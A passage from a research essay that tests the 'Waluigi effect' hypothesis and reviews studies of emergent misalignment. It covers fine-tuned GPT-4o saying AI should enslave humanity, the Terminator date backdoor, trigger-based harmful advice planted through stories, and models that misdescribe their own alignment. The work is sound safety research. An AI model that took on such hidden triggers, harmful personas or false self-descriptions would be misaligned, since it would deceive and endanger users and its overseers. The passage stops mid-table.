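The other two models help explain a positive result. If the croissant-lover prompt works better in all three fine-tuned copies than in the base model, fine-tuning has probably just made the model better at playing characters. The copy trained to love croissants can again be used for the reverse test, and it also shows whether learning any strong opinion about croissants makes a model more responsive to both kinds of croissant character.

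Detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many training runs per model as detecting a difference of the same size between two rates, because an interaction combines four rates. When the trait is moral, the unrelated character also has to be about as hard to play as the opposite one, so a kindly jazz lover would be too easy a comparison for a villain. Yi and colleagues found that finished assistants' acting quality dropped most between flawed but good characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), with only a small further drop for villains.

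### How post-training changes responses to personas

Most models' responses to personas change during post-training even when nobody is trying to invert anything. The most detailed measurements are in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026). They compared seven open post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their base models (two share one), using 57 attributes such as age, religion, risk tolerance and empathy. The models chose between two answers to questions about opinions, everyday decisions and whether other people's behaviour was acceptable. Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, for instance from low to high risk tolerance, and measured how far the log odds of the two answers moved.

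Post-training multiplied the average effect of an attribute by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example conversations strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender for all three question types. A persona that pushed the base model toward an answer usually pushed the post-trained model the same way.

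These results make it likely that an opposite-persona prompt will work better after post-training in many models, simply because most persona prompts do. A researcher can check this by scoring the jazz lover on questions about jazz as well as croissants, then comparing the factors by which training multiplies each persona's effect. Suppose that before training, the croissant lover moves the log odds of praising croissants by 1.4 and the jazz lover moves the log odds of praising jazz by 0.7. If training doubles both effects, the croissant effect grows by 1.4 and the jazz effect by only 0.7, so the absolute increases differ even though the multiplier is the same.

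Because the multipliers vary so much between attributes, one control persona isn't enough. With 20 control personas, the researcher can check whether the opposite persona's multiplier is larger than all of theirs. If the opposite persona were no different from the controls, its multiplier would be the largest by chance in about one of every 21 experiments.

The same study shows why experimenters should control the wording and length of prompts. The pattern of multipliers measured with one wording often predicted responses to another wording poorly, so each persona should be tested with several descriptions. In base models, a single trait statement had only 2% to 10% as much effect within a full personal profile as it had on its own. If the line about croissants sits in a longer or richer description than the line about jazz, it may look weaker for that reason alone.

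The stable directions are compatible with inversion. The hypothesis predicts that an opposite persona will be easier to bring out, which can happen without any persona's effect reversing. Zhou and colleagues also did not choose attributes that were opposites of what the developers had trained for. Their analysis would miss an opposite persona that post-training created from nothing, because their multipliers scale effects in the base model, and any multiple of zero is zero.

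Their results do suggest that if post-training affects one persona much more than others, it is more likely to do so during fine-tuning on example conversations than during the later preference training with DPO. They could separate the two stages in three model families with published intermediate versions. A single multiplier described the effect of preference training fairly well, leaving 22% to 31% of the error that came from assuming no change, but it left 63% to 97% for fine-tuning. Researchers can use the published versions to test whether fine-tuning affects one persona much more than others, without training any models themselves.

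### When the prompt gives away the answer

A model playing someone described as loving croissants can mostly take its answers about croissants from the description. Bose ran into this problem when repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. The agreeable persona was someone who "values group harmony highly", and one of the experiments measured whether the model would go along with a group's wrong answer. In an experiment on returning favours, the persona determined the outcome, so there was no effect of the favour to measure. The agreeable persona agreed to a demanding request 100% of the time and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not anyone had done them a favour first.

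The croissant experiment partly avoids this because every model gets the same wording. But training could change how closely a model follows explicit wording, and if every model praises croissants 98% of the time, there is almost no room to measure an increase. Researchers should choose descriptions that make the untrained model praise croissants about half the time. They should also include a prompt that asks for the reverse of the model's usual character without mentioning food. The untrained model has no particular reason to praise croissants in response, so frequent praise from the trained model would be good evidence for Nardo's idea that reversing a known character is easy.

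Bose also compared prompts that named the psychology experiment with prompts that presented the same task as routine. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B went along with the group's wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. Two Llama models hardly changed. Mentioning Waluigi in a prompt could have the same kind of effect, which may partly explain why the Waluigi prompt worked so well in the 2023 experiment on false answers.

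Another check is to test the model on invented material. When the prompt named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B the agreeable persona, the model followed the group 46.2% of the time in the textbook line-length task, but only 3.8% of the time in a version with made-up symbols. It may have been reproducing what its training data said about the famous experiment, although the two versions were not equally difficult. A test of inversion could include a made-up pastry that appears in no forum post. If training on P made −P easier to elicit for croissants but not for the made-up pastry, the model might be reproducing Nardo's example from its training data.

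### Measuring flips and recoveries

Testing claim (b), that conversations drift to the opposite persona and stay there, requires long conversations. An experiment could start 1,000 conversations with a model that shows P and continue each for 100 turns on varied topics. After each reply, the researcher would copy the conversation, use the copy to ask a question that reveals the trait, and then delete the copy. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure models at many points in long coding sessions without the questions affecting what came later.

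The flip rate is the number of moves from P to −P divided by the number of turns that began in P. A reply that shows neither trait is not-P and should be counted separately. When a conversation flips, the researcher continues it in three copies for a fixed number of turns. In the first, the user carries on neutrally. In the second, the user tries to restore the original persona, for example by being friendly and reminding the model what it said earlier. In the third, the user sends messages of the same length that are unrelated to the persona, to check whether any interruption would work as well. The recovery rate is the number of moves back to P divided by the number of turns that began in −P.

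The researcher should write the users' messages in advance, because a simulated user who answers rudeness with rudeness may keep the model rude. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, although that message itself depends on the conversation.

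Suppose the flip rate is 1% per turn. If the recovery rate is 20%, a very long conversation spends about 1 / (1 + 20), or 5%, of its turns in −P. If the recovery rate is 0.1%, it spends about 91% of them there. If the opposite persona were a lasting state, the recovery rate with neutral users would be close to zero and far below the flip rate, and it would stay very low even when users tried to restore the original persona. If both rates were very low, the model would just be consistent, and P would be as lasting as −P.

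It takes many turns to show that the recovery rate is close to zero. If 100 flipped conversations continue for 20 turns each and none recovers, the 95% upper limit on the recovery rate is about 3 / 2,000, or 0.15% per turn. This treats the turns as independent, so the true limit will be somewhat higher. If the rate were 5% per turn, about 64 of the 100 conversations would recover within 20 turns. The researcher should also plot how many conversations are still flipped after each turn, because an average can hide a mixture in which most recover at once and a few never do.

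In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models sequences of similar questions and counted how often refusals, flattery and factual errors continued from one reply to the next. On one set of harmful requests, a model that had just refused complied with the next request 10% of the time, while a model that had just complied refused the next 33% of the time. Compliance was therefore less stable than refusal, the reverse of what a lasting jailbroken state would produce. But the models were finished assistants, and the requests involved no jailbreak or opposite persona.

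Much of this consistency seems to have come from asking similar questions in a row. Simhi and colleagues add the chance of staying in one state to the chance of staying in the other, and the sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. The sum averaged 1.57 and 1.59 for the two sets of harmful requests. When they held the question fixed in one of the models and varied only what had come before, the sums were 1.17 and 1.05, so the previous reply still had some effect.

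Shuffling the questions so that the topic kept changing also mostly removed the effect. This suggests that changing the subject is a useful test. A persona ought to survive the change, since someone who is rude about films is usually rude about cookery too. If a flipped model becomes polite again as soon as the subject changes, it was probably continuing a pattern in the text.

### What happens to personas in long conversations

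Several studies have measured how assigned or trained personas change over time, and in most of them the model returns to its default behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and other work in which they returned to their default patterns. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Persistent Personas?*, for which they told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds.

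The models gradually stopped sounding like their characters, especially when users asked for practical help. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the characters' and toward those of the same model with no persona. They also refused more unsafe requests as the conversations went on. A villain who turns into a polite assistant has arguably become his own opposite, so we can't tell inversion from a return to the default by looking only at villains. But the eight characters have different opposites, and on average the models playing them became more like the same default assistant.

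Ding and colleagues studied the assistant persona itself. A model that claims no preferences in a new chat may name Python as its favourite programming language after hours of coding. The researchers scored how assistant-like replies were from 0 to 3, and compared replies after real coding sessions with replies after meaningless text of the same length. In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real text. Across 57 sessions, the drop was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. A coding assistant with a favourite language is less reserved, but it hasn't become obstructive or deceitful, so this change is closer to not-P than to −P.

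The size of the drop is also uncertain. The main judge gave an average of 0.165 across the 57 sessions for one model, but when five different judges scored the replies, they disagreed about whether there was a drop. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant restored its usual manner in nearly every case. But in a test of whether models kept to a required format, an exchange that didn't mention the persona helped just as much as a reminder. The experiment above includes unrelated messages for this reason.

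Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift levels off. They measured how far the predictions of three open models were from GPT-4.1's over short conversations, and then fitted the equation

change at the next turn = a + b × current drift

A negative b means large drifts tend to shrink, and the drift settles at −a/b, where the change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the goal lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6. The same equation could describe a model's rudeness, and a negative b would indicate recovery. But random noise also makes b negative, because a lower measurement usually follows an unusually high one even if nothing has changed. To avoid this, a researcher should ask several probing questions at each turn and use some to measure the current level and others to measure the change.

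Nardo's word "attractor" implies that conversations don't just drift, but end up in the same state even when they start in different ways. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested for this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. For each model, they had copies debate each other for 20 turns on 20 topics. The debates began alike, but each model's replies moved toward their own characteristic region, as measured by text similarity. Similar regions appeared when they removed the opposing roles and when they repeated some of the debates.

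Their main score for how well the regions are separated is less convincing. They report that it exceeds 1 for every model, but the formula guarantees this. Two models with the same average end point and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence. In any case, the models mostly settled into their own habits of style, such as Claude Haiku's tendency to comment on the debate itself. When different models debated, some partners shifted toward the other model's style, which is another reason not to let a second model improvise the user's part.

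The equivalent evidence for claim (b) would be that conversations on many topics end in −P after the model is trained on P, and that the same conversations don't end in −P without that training.

### If the flipped persona is hiding

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a polite reply after a flip isn't a recovery, because the flipped persona may only be pretending. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, shows that a change of identity can go unnoticed in normal conversation. The study began when Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, started to talk about Paul as somebody else. Whenever a session resumed, the software had been leaving Paul's description out of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives) while keeping the earlier conversation.

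Fraile Navarro recreated the fault after a series of automated check-ins. The agent went wrong in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of 20 with it. Contradicting the agent brought back normal conversation in 13 of the 37. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered whom the user was talking to. None identified itself as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents that had kept the description. A later, more detailed coding of the answers changed these counts to 1 of 18 and 17 of 17. Restoring the description at the next turn brought Paul back in all 10 test sessions.

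So a friendly reply is weak evidence that the original persona has returned, and a test of recovery should include direct questions about identity. But the identity behind the normal conversation was Claude, the model's default, not an opposite of Paul. The model also answered the question about its identity honestly, which a deceptive persona might not do.

A better test is whether another flip becomes less likely as polite replies accumulate after the first. On Nardo's account, one outburst rules out the sincere persona for good, so even after 50 polite replies, the conversation should remain more likely to flip than one that never has. If the model is only continuing the recent pattern of the text, each polite reply should make another outburst less likely, until the risk is the same as in a conversation that never flipped. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply influenced the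 next one much more than replies two or three turns back did. This fits the recent-pattern explanation better, though they weren't studying opposite personas.

The defender could say that the hidden persona rarely appears, but then has to say how rarely before the experiment begins. If it appears in 2% of turns, it has less than a 2% chance of staying hidden for 200. If it appears only on a particular occasion, such as after a message saying that nobody is watching, the defender should name the occasion, and the researcher can create it in conversations that have flipped and in others that never did. If −P is no more common in the conversations that flipped, the defender's prediction has failed.

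## Opposite character or general misalignment: what fine-tuning shows

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in every conversation, whereas a prompt can bring out a bad character only within one. Since 2025, fine-tuning has produced the best evidence on what sort of character appears when an assistant misbehaves. Most of that evidence concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain.

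### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck.

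According to a Japanese press summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When asked for its philosophical views, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate over 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

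Two controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect. Fine-tuning on nearly identical insecure code that the user had requested for a security class didn't produce it on the standard questions either, so bad code can't be the whole cause. In the original version, the reply implies that the assistant is sabotaging a trusting user, while in the teaching version it implies that the assistant is doing as the user asked. This fits the persona selection account that Marks and colleagues propose.

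*Conditional misalignment*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that the teaching control can also produce misalignment. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the teaching version showed a good deal of it when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings.

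Misalignment triggered by a prompt could be mistaken for inversion. In some of the experiments, the training data included a system prompt that made the bad behaviour seem acceptable. That prompt later triggered misalignment, and so did prompts of a similar form with the opposite meaning. If an instruction to behave well triggered bad behaviour, a researcher might report a Waluigi effect, when the model was only responding to the instruction's resemblance to the training prompt.

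### The comparison with a jailbroken model

Betley and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for telling the rival explanations apart.

| Model | Explicit harmful requests | Unrelated, harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Refuses | Answers normally |
| Jailbroken model | Often complies | Answers normally, with few exceptions |
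| Insecure-code model | Refuses far more often than the jailbroken model | Gives misaligned answers, about 20% of the time on the eight selected questions |

If emergent misalignment were only a loss of refusals, the jailbroken model should have shown more of it than the insecure-code model, but it didn't. The result therefore distinguishes a general shift toward bad behaviour from ordinary jailbreak vulnerability, though not from an opposite persona, because the opposite of a harmless assistant would also give harmful answers.

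In a parallel case, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward the open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Within 60 training steps, the share of these requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%, but the extreme answers typical of emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

This is weaker support than it appears. The same training penalised the model for answering harmful requests in ordinary wording, so it may have learned to behave badly only when it saw maths. Rewriting the standard questions as maths problems would test this. Khursheed and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which simpler training against refusals did cause emergent misalignment. A jailbroken comparison model is therefore a good control only if the researcher checks what else its training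 changed.

### Opposite or stock villain?

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code and found no detectable loss of accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, although GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. If emergent misalignment completely reversed the assistant, the result should also be rather stupid, like the reverse of Nardo's sketch of ChatGPT. A model that keeps its knowledge but turns against its users seems closer to a film villain than to an inverted assistant.

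If knowledge is an ability rather than a character trait, an inverted persona could keep it. The case for inversion would then have to rest on other traits, but the usual tests for emergent misalignment measure almost nothing except badness.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but they behaved hardly any better. When the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies to each question, 65% of the insecure-code model's replies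 were harmful, as were 97% of the security-advice model's.

Weckauff and colleagues call models of the second kind "inverted-persona" models, meaning that the model's self-description doesn't match its behaviour. The term is unrelated to the Waluigi effect, but the result might still support that hypothesis, which describes a harmful character that claims to be good. Alternatively, the training may have changed how the model answers users without changing what it has learned to say about itself. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own reply out of a pair, it recognised 97% of its mildest replies and only 14% of its most harmful ones, a pattern that either lying or an outdated self-image would produce.

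Fine-tuning the same assistant on different kinds of bad data produces different characters. If each fine-tuned model were simply the assistant's opposite, the models should resemble one another more closely than they do.

The character may not be very coherent, either. Costa and Vicente had models answer the same questionnaire items repeatedly while playing the same persona. Training on insecure code reduced their measure of consistency by 75% on average, meaning that answers varied about four times as much. Training on secure code reduced it by 60%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the instability. But the secure-code models' answers mostly varied by a single point, while the insecure-code models' answers more often jumped by two or more. The researchers suggest that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as making the assistant darker.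 Such damage could make a model occasionally contradict its trained traits without giving it the opposite ones.

A researcher could learn what a stock villain looks like in a particular model by creating one deliberately. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training data in which health questions get answers in an openly evil voice whenever the words "persona: evil" come first. If a model fine-tuned on insecure code had the same tastes, manner and politics as this deliberate villain, and these weren't the reverse of the original assistant's, it would be better described as a stock villain than as an inverted assistant.

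### Replications and base models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

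The researchers defined emergent misalignment as the gap between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code, which excludes any damage that fine-tuning itself might do. Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant gap in both training runs. Three others showed one in a single run. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse on the same test, but that is less surprising because many of the test sentences are about harm and safety.

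The controls can also fail in smaller models. Nadaf trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the original datasets. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on code for teaching, the reverse of the original pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some.

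Nobody has trained base models to be good assistants, so if they become misaligned in the same way, the effect doesn't need prior training toward P. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in only one of two runs for three models, two of which were base models. Zhang and colleagues also mention that Betley and colleagues found signs of it in a pre-trained model in their later paper. Prior training toward good behaviour is therefore probably unnecessary, though one run out of two is thin evidence.

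Prior training could still make the effect stronger, which is closer to claim (a). On a ten-point scale, the average gap was 3.74 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 for its base model. Across all the models, those that started better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for size.

This is the most suggestive result for the hypothesis in the literature on emergent misalignment, but a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points. Suppose, to use invented starting points, that the assistant scores 9 after secure code and the base model scores 6.5. Insecure code then takes the assistant to 5.26 and the base model to 4.68. The assistant has fallen about twice as far but is still better behaved than the base model, whereas inversion would require it to end up below the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein prefer to describe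 the pattern as an erosion of earlier alignment, and warn that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Erosion need not return a model to base-model behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pre-trained versions on 320 questions designed to elicit harmful answers. The typical harmlessness score differed significantly in all seven comparisons. Scores on individual questions had an average correlation of only about 0.30, so the pre-trained model's score accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. A simple return to base-model behaviour would produce a much closer match. However, the significance tests don't establish whether the misaligned models were worse than the pre-trained ones, as models with an opposite persona would have to be.

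Timing is a further, weaker clue. In the runs where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint where they still looked aligned. If reversing the assistant's character took only a bit or two of information, one might expect it to happen early. But "looked aligned" here means only that any difference wasn't statistically significant, so a small change could have begun sooner.

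### Does better training make the fall worse?

Researchers can test this better by giving some copies of one model extra training toward good behaviour, then training every copy on the same bad data. Comparing different models can't settle the question, because they differ in so many ways.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models, which had been pre-trained on different text about AI, on each of three sets of bad advice. All four became misaligned every time. The model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AIs had made the fewest bad choices before fine-tuning, but afterwards its answers were about as extreme as the others'. Its pre-training gave it no real protection, but it also didn't become clearly worse than the other models, which inversion would require.

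*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though it calls the evidence preliminary. A model was trained with reinforcement learning to strengthen beneficial traits, then both it and its earlier version were trained on bad medical advice. Both got worse at health questions, but the model with the extra training deteriorated much less in other areas.

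Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking them. After 60 steps, the rule-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in maths form, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared. A version trained without the rule against harm learned just as slowly, so the delay had little to do with that rule.

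The rule-trained models did justify their harmful answers differently from the original model. Before 92% of those answers, they reasoned in writing that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade is a small weapon. The figure was 34% for the original model after the same training. The rule-trained models still treated the rules as binding and looked for exceptions, whereas an opposite character would presumably reject the rules or enjoy breaking them.

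Extra training toward good behaviour did not make the bad behaviour easier to train in any of these experiments, though a test with prompts might give a different result.

### The Terminator experiment

The closest thing to a controlled inversion is an experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025). In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, a robot arrives from the future to kill a woman named Sarah Connor. In several sequels, a robot of the same type protects people. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the behaviour of the protective versions and labelled each example with the year of the story, such as 1995 for the second film and 2004 for the third. They left out the year 1984 and every example of malevolent behaviour.

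When the model was then told that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals and said that it existed to destroy humans. It had been fine-tuned only to be good, and neither the date nor this behaviour had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

This result satisfies the literal wording of claim (a). Telling an ordinary chatbot that it is 1984 gives it no reason to want anyone dead, so training toward P has made −P much easier to elicit with that prompt. The result also resembles Nardo's argument about description length, because training had already established the character and the user only had to supply the date.

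But the model had already learned about the killer in pre-training, probably from plots, scripts and reviews of the first film. Once it had inferred that it was the Terminator, the date determined which version it played, and the 1984 version happened to be evil. The same paper reports a similar effect that involves no opposites. A model fine-tuned on archaic bird names began to act like someone from the 19th century, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) recounts. In both cases the model seems to have inferred a character or a setting from narrow clues and then filled in the rest from pre-training.

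The year is a small complication, because 1984 is also the title of George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state and could make a model's answers darker by itself. Researchers should check this by giving the same date to a model trained on an unrelated character.

### A character with no evil version

The missing control is a character who doesn't appear in the model's pretraining data. A researcher could invent a travelling vet, Oona Pell, and fine-tune the model on stories in which she is kind to animals and their owners in 1995, 2004, 2017 and 2020. The model would then answer questions as Oona in 1987. She shouldn't be a robot or a visitor from the future, because the model might then draw on what it learned about the Terminator in pretraining.

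Researchers can use other invented characters to test whether the method works. Before the main training, they would train the model on stories about what two such characters, one cruel and the other merely odd, did in 1987.

| Character | What the model has read about the missing year | Prediction if it recalls a known version | Prediction if good training creates an opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
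| Terminator | A killer | Malevolent | Malevolent |
| Oona Pell | Nothing | Kind, as in other years | Cruel |
| Second vet | Cruel to animals | Cruel | Cruel |
| Third vet | Kind, but always talking about bees | Kind, and talks about bees | Cruel |

*Story Imprinting* suggests that the preparation is feasible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about helpful people, including 100 in which the helper began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. So a small number of stories about a fictional person can make an assistant behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appears.

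That experiment is also relevant to Nardo's argument from storytelling. Helpful characters who turn on people are familiar in fiction, and a model can evidently carry that plot over into its own conversations. In further experiments, the assistant took on the quirks of helpful characters more readily than those of dismissive ones, so a traitor who begins as a good adviser may be a more dangerous influence than an obvious villain. But the model learned betrayal from stories that contained it, not from training on kindness alone. It may also matter that the stories reached the model as replies to a user's request. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas questions and answers based on the same material did.

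If Oona turned cruel in 1987, that would be strong evidence of inversion, though the test should be repeated with several invented characters. If Oona stayed kind while the second vet turned cruel, recall would be enough to explain the Terminator result. A gap in a saintly person's life story might suggest a dark secret, so some versions should leave out a year from the middle of a dull career.

Recall could still cause trouble for real chatbots. Their training text contains many rebellious AIs, which puts an AI assistant in a position more like the Terminator's than Oona's. Developers could respond by changing what models read about AI, but that would help little if good training itself created the opposite character.

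### Two copies with opposite tastes

A variant of the insecure-code experiment could distinguish an opposite character from a villain. Researchers would give two copies of a model the same good manners but opposite tastes, then corrupt both in the same way.

1. Train one copy of a base model to be a helpful assistant that loves croissants, and another to be an equally helpful assistant that hates them. The taste should come up in the same conversations as the helpfulness, so that it belongs to the same character.
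2. Fine-tune both copies on identical bad medical advice, which affects small models more reliably than insecure code does. Fine-tune further copies on good medical advice as a control.
3. Check that the bad advice has made both copies misaligned in general. If it hasn't, there is no new character to examine.
4. Ask every copy about croissants, and about other foods that never came up in training.

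The table gives invented percentages of replies that praise croissants, assuming the base model praises them half the time. The gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's.

| Result | Copy trained to love them | Copy trained to hate them | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad advice | 90% | 10% | +80 | 50% |
| The whole character reverses | 20% | 80% | −60 | 50% |
| Only morally loaded traits change | 90% | 10% | +80 | 50% |
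| Both return to the base model's behaviour | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Both become villains who despise everything | 50% | 2% | +48 | 26% |

The test needs two copies because the result from one can be ambiguous. If the croissant lover drops from 90% to 50%, it may have returned to the base model's behaviour or started to dislike everything. The croissant hater's score distinguishes the two cases, since it rises to 50% in the first and falls to 2% in the second. Only inversion makes the gap, the lover's score minus the hater's, negative. Extreme answers of the kind Costa and Vicente observed could widen the gap or make it noisier, but they shouldn't change its sign in a large sample.

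The researcher should subtract the effect of fine-tuning on good medical advice from the effect of fine-tuning on bad medical advice. If the good advice shrinks the gap from 80 to 45 points and the bad advice shrinks it from 80 to 40, the badness of the advice accounts for only five points of the change.

A gap that stayed at +80 would rule out a reversal of the assistant's whole character, which is the inversion with the shortest description according to the description-length argument. It wouldn't rule out a narrower inversion, in which training a model to be harmless makes only harmfulness easier to bring out. Testing for that still requires the comparison with a model that never had the harmlessness training.

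Khursheed and colleagues came close to running half of this experiment. Their rules included two arbitrary preferences, one for six cheeses common in America over six European ones and one for American companies over foreign ones. After training that rewarded harmful answers or cheating on coding tasks, the models mostly kept the cheese preference. The preference for American companies often weakened, but this also happened when the later training rewarded nothing that conflicted with the rules, so a general weakening from further training is a better explanation than inversion.

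No model in the study showed the opposite cheese preference. The original gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the American cheeses, so losing the preference would have looked the same as reversing it. Because the models never became broadly misaligned, the surviving preference shows only that a model can learn to break some of its rules without acting against the rest.

*Story Imprinting* offers a better starting point because it already has the two copies. It fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories in which a helper's body language suggests a liking for spreadsheets and a dislike of giving emotional support, and trained a second group of models on stories with the opposite tastes. It ran each version four times and included a neutral one. The helpers never state their preferences and always give good advice, yet the models trained on the stories with a dislike of spreadsheets became less likely to choose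 spreadsheet tasks. The remaining step is to fine-tune both groups on bad medical advice and offer them the same choice again. If both groups' spreadsheet preferences reversed, neither general misalignment nor a return to the original model's preferences would explain it.

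## What internal measurements can settle

Identical replies can have different causes. With an open model, researchers can look at what changes inside it, then undo one change at a time and see which behaviour stops.

### Finding and testing a direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for that token, known as its activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A direction is another list of the same length. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect replies with the trait and replies without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

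v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the topic. For example, if each list had only two entries, and replies from croissant-haters averaged (5, 2) while neutral replies averaged (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0).

Researchers then test the direction by changing the activations h while the model is writing:

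steering: h → h + αv

removal: h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here α is the strength of the steering, v̂ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and h · v̂ is the projection, or how far the activations lie along the direction. Steering tests whether the direction can produce the trait, and removal tests whether the model needs the direction to express the trait. In the example, removal turns (−3, 2) into (0, 2). The neutral replies had a first entry of 1, so a projection of 0 is not quite neutral, and it is safer to reset the projection to the neutral average.

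The two groups of replies should differ only in the trait. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. If the croissant-haters write shorter replies than the neutral group, the direction found by comparing them will partly represent brevity.

The choice of comparison group matters even more for inversion. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) popularised this method for character traits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations under evil and kind system prompts, and found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along the resulting directions. But the negative of an evil-minus-kind direction is kind minus evil by definition, so such a direction can't show whether a model represents kindness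 and evil as opposites.

Testing whether the two traits are opposites inside the model takes three groups of replies, from croissant-haters, croissant-lovers and a neutral group. The researcher subtracts the neutral average from each of the other two averages, then calculates the cosine between the resulting directions. If the lovers average (−3, 2), the cosine is −1 and the traits are opposites. If they average (1, 6), the cosine is 0, and subtracting the haters' direction would not produce a croissant-lover.

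### What each explanation predicts

The hypothesis is about training, so the most important direction is the one that training on P adds, labeled "training direction" in the table. To find it, a researcher feeds the same text to the croissant-hating copy and to the copy trained on neutral facts about croissants, then subtracts the neutral copy's average activations from the croissant-hating copy's.

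| Explanation | Training direction | Shared misalignment direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
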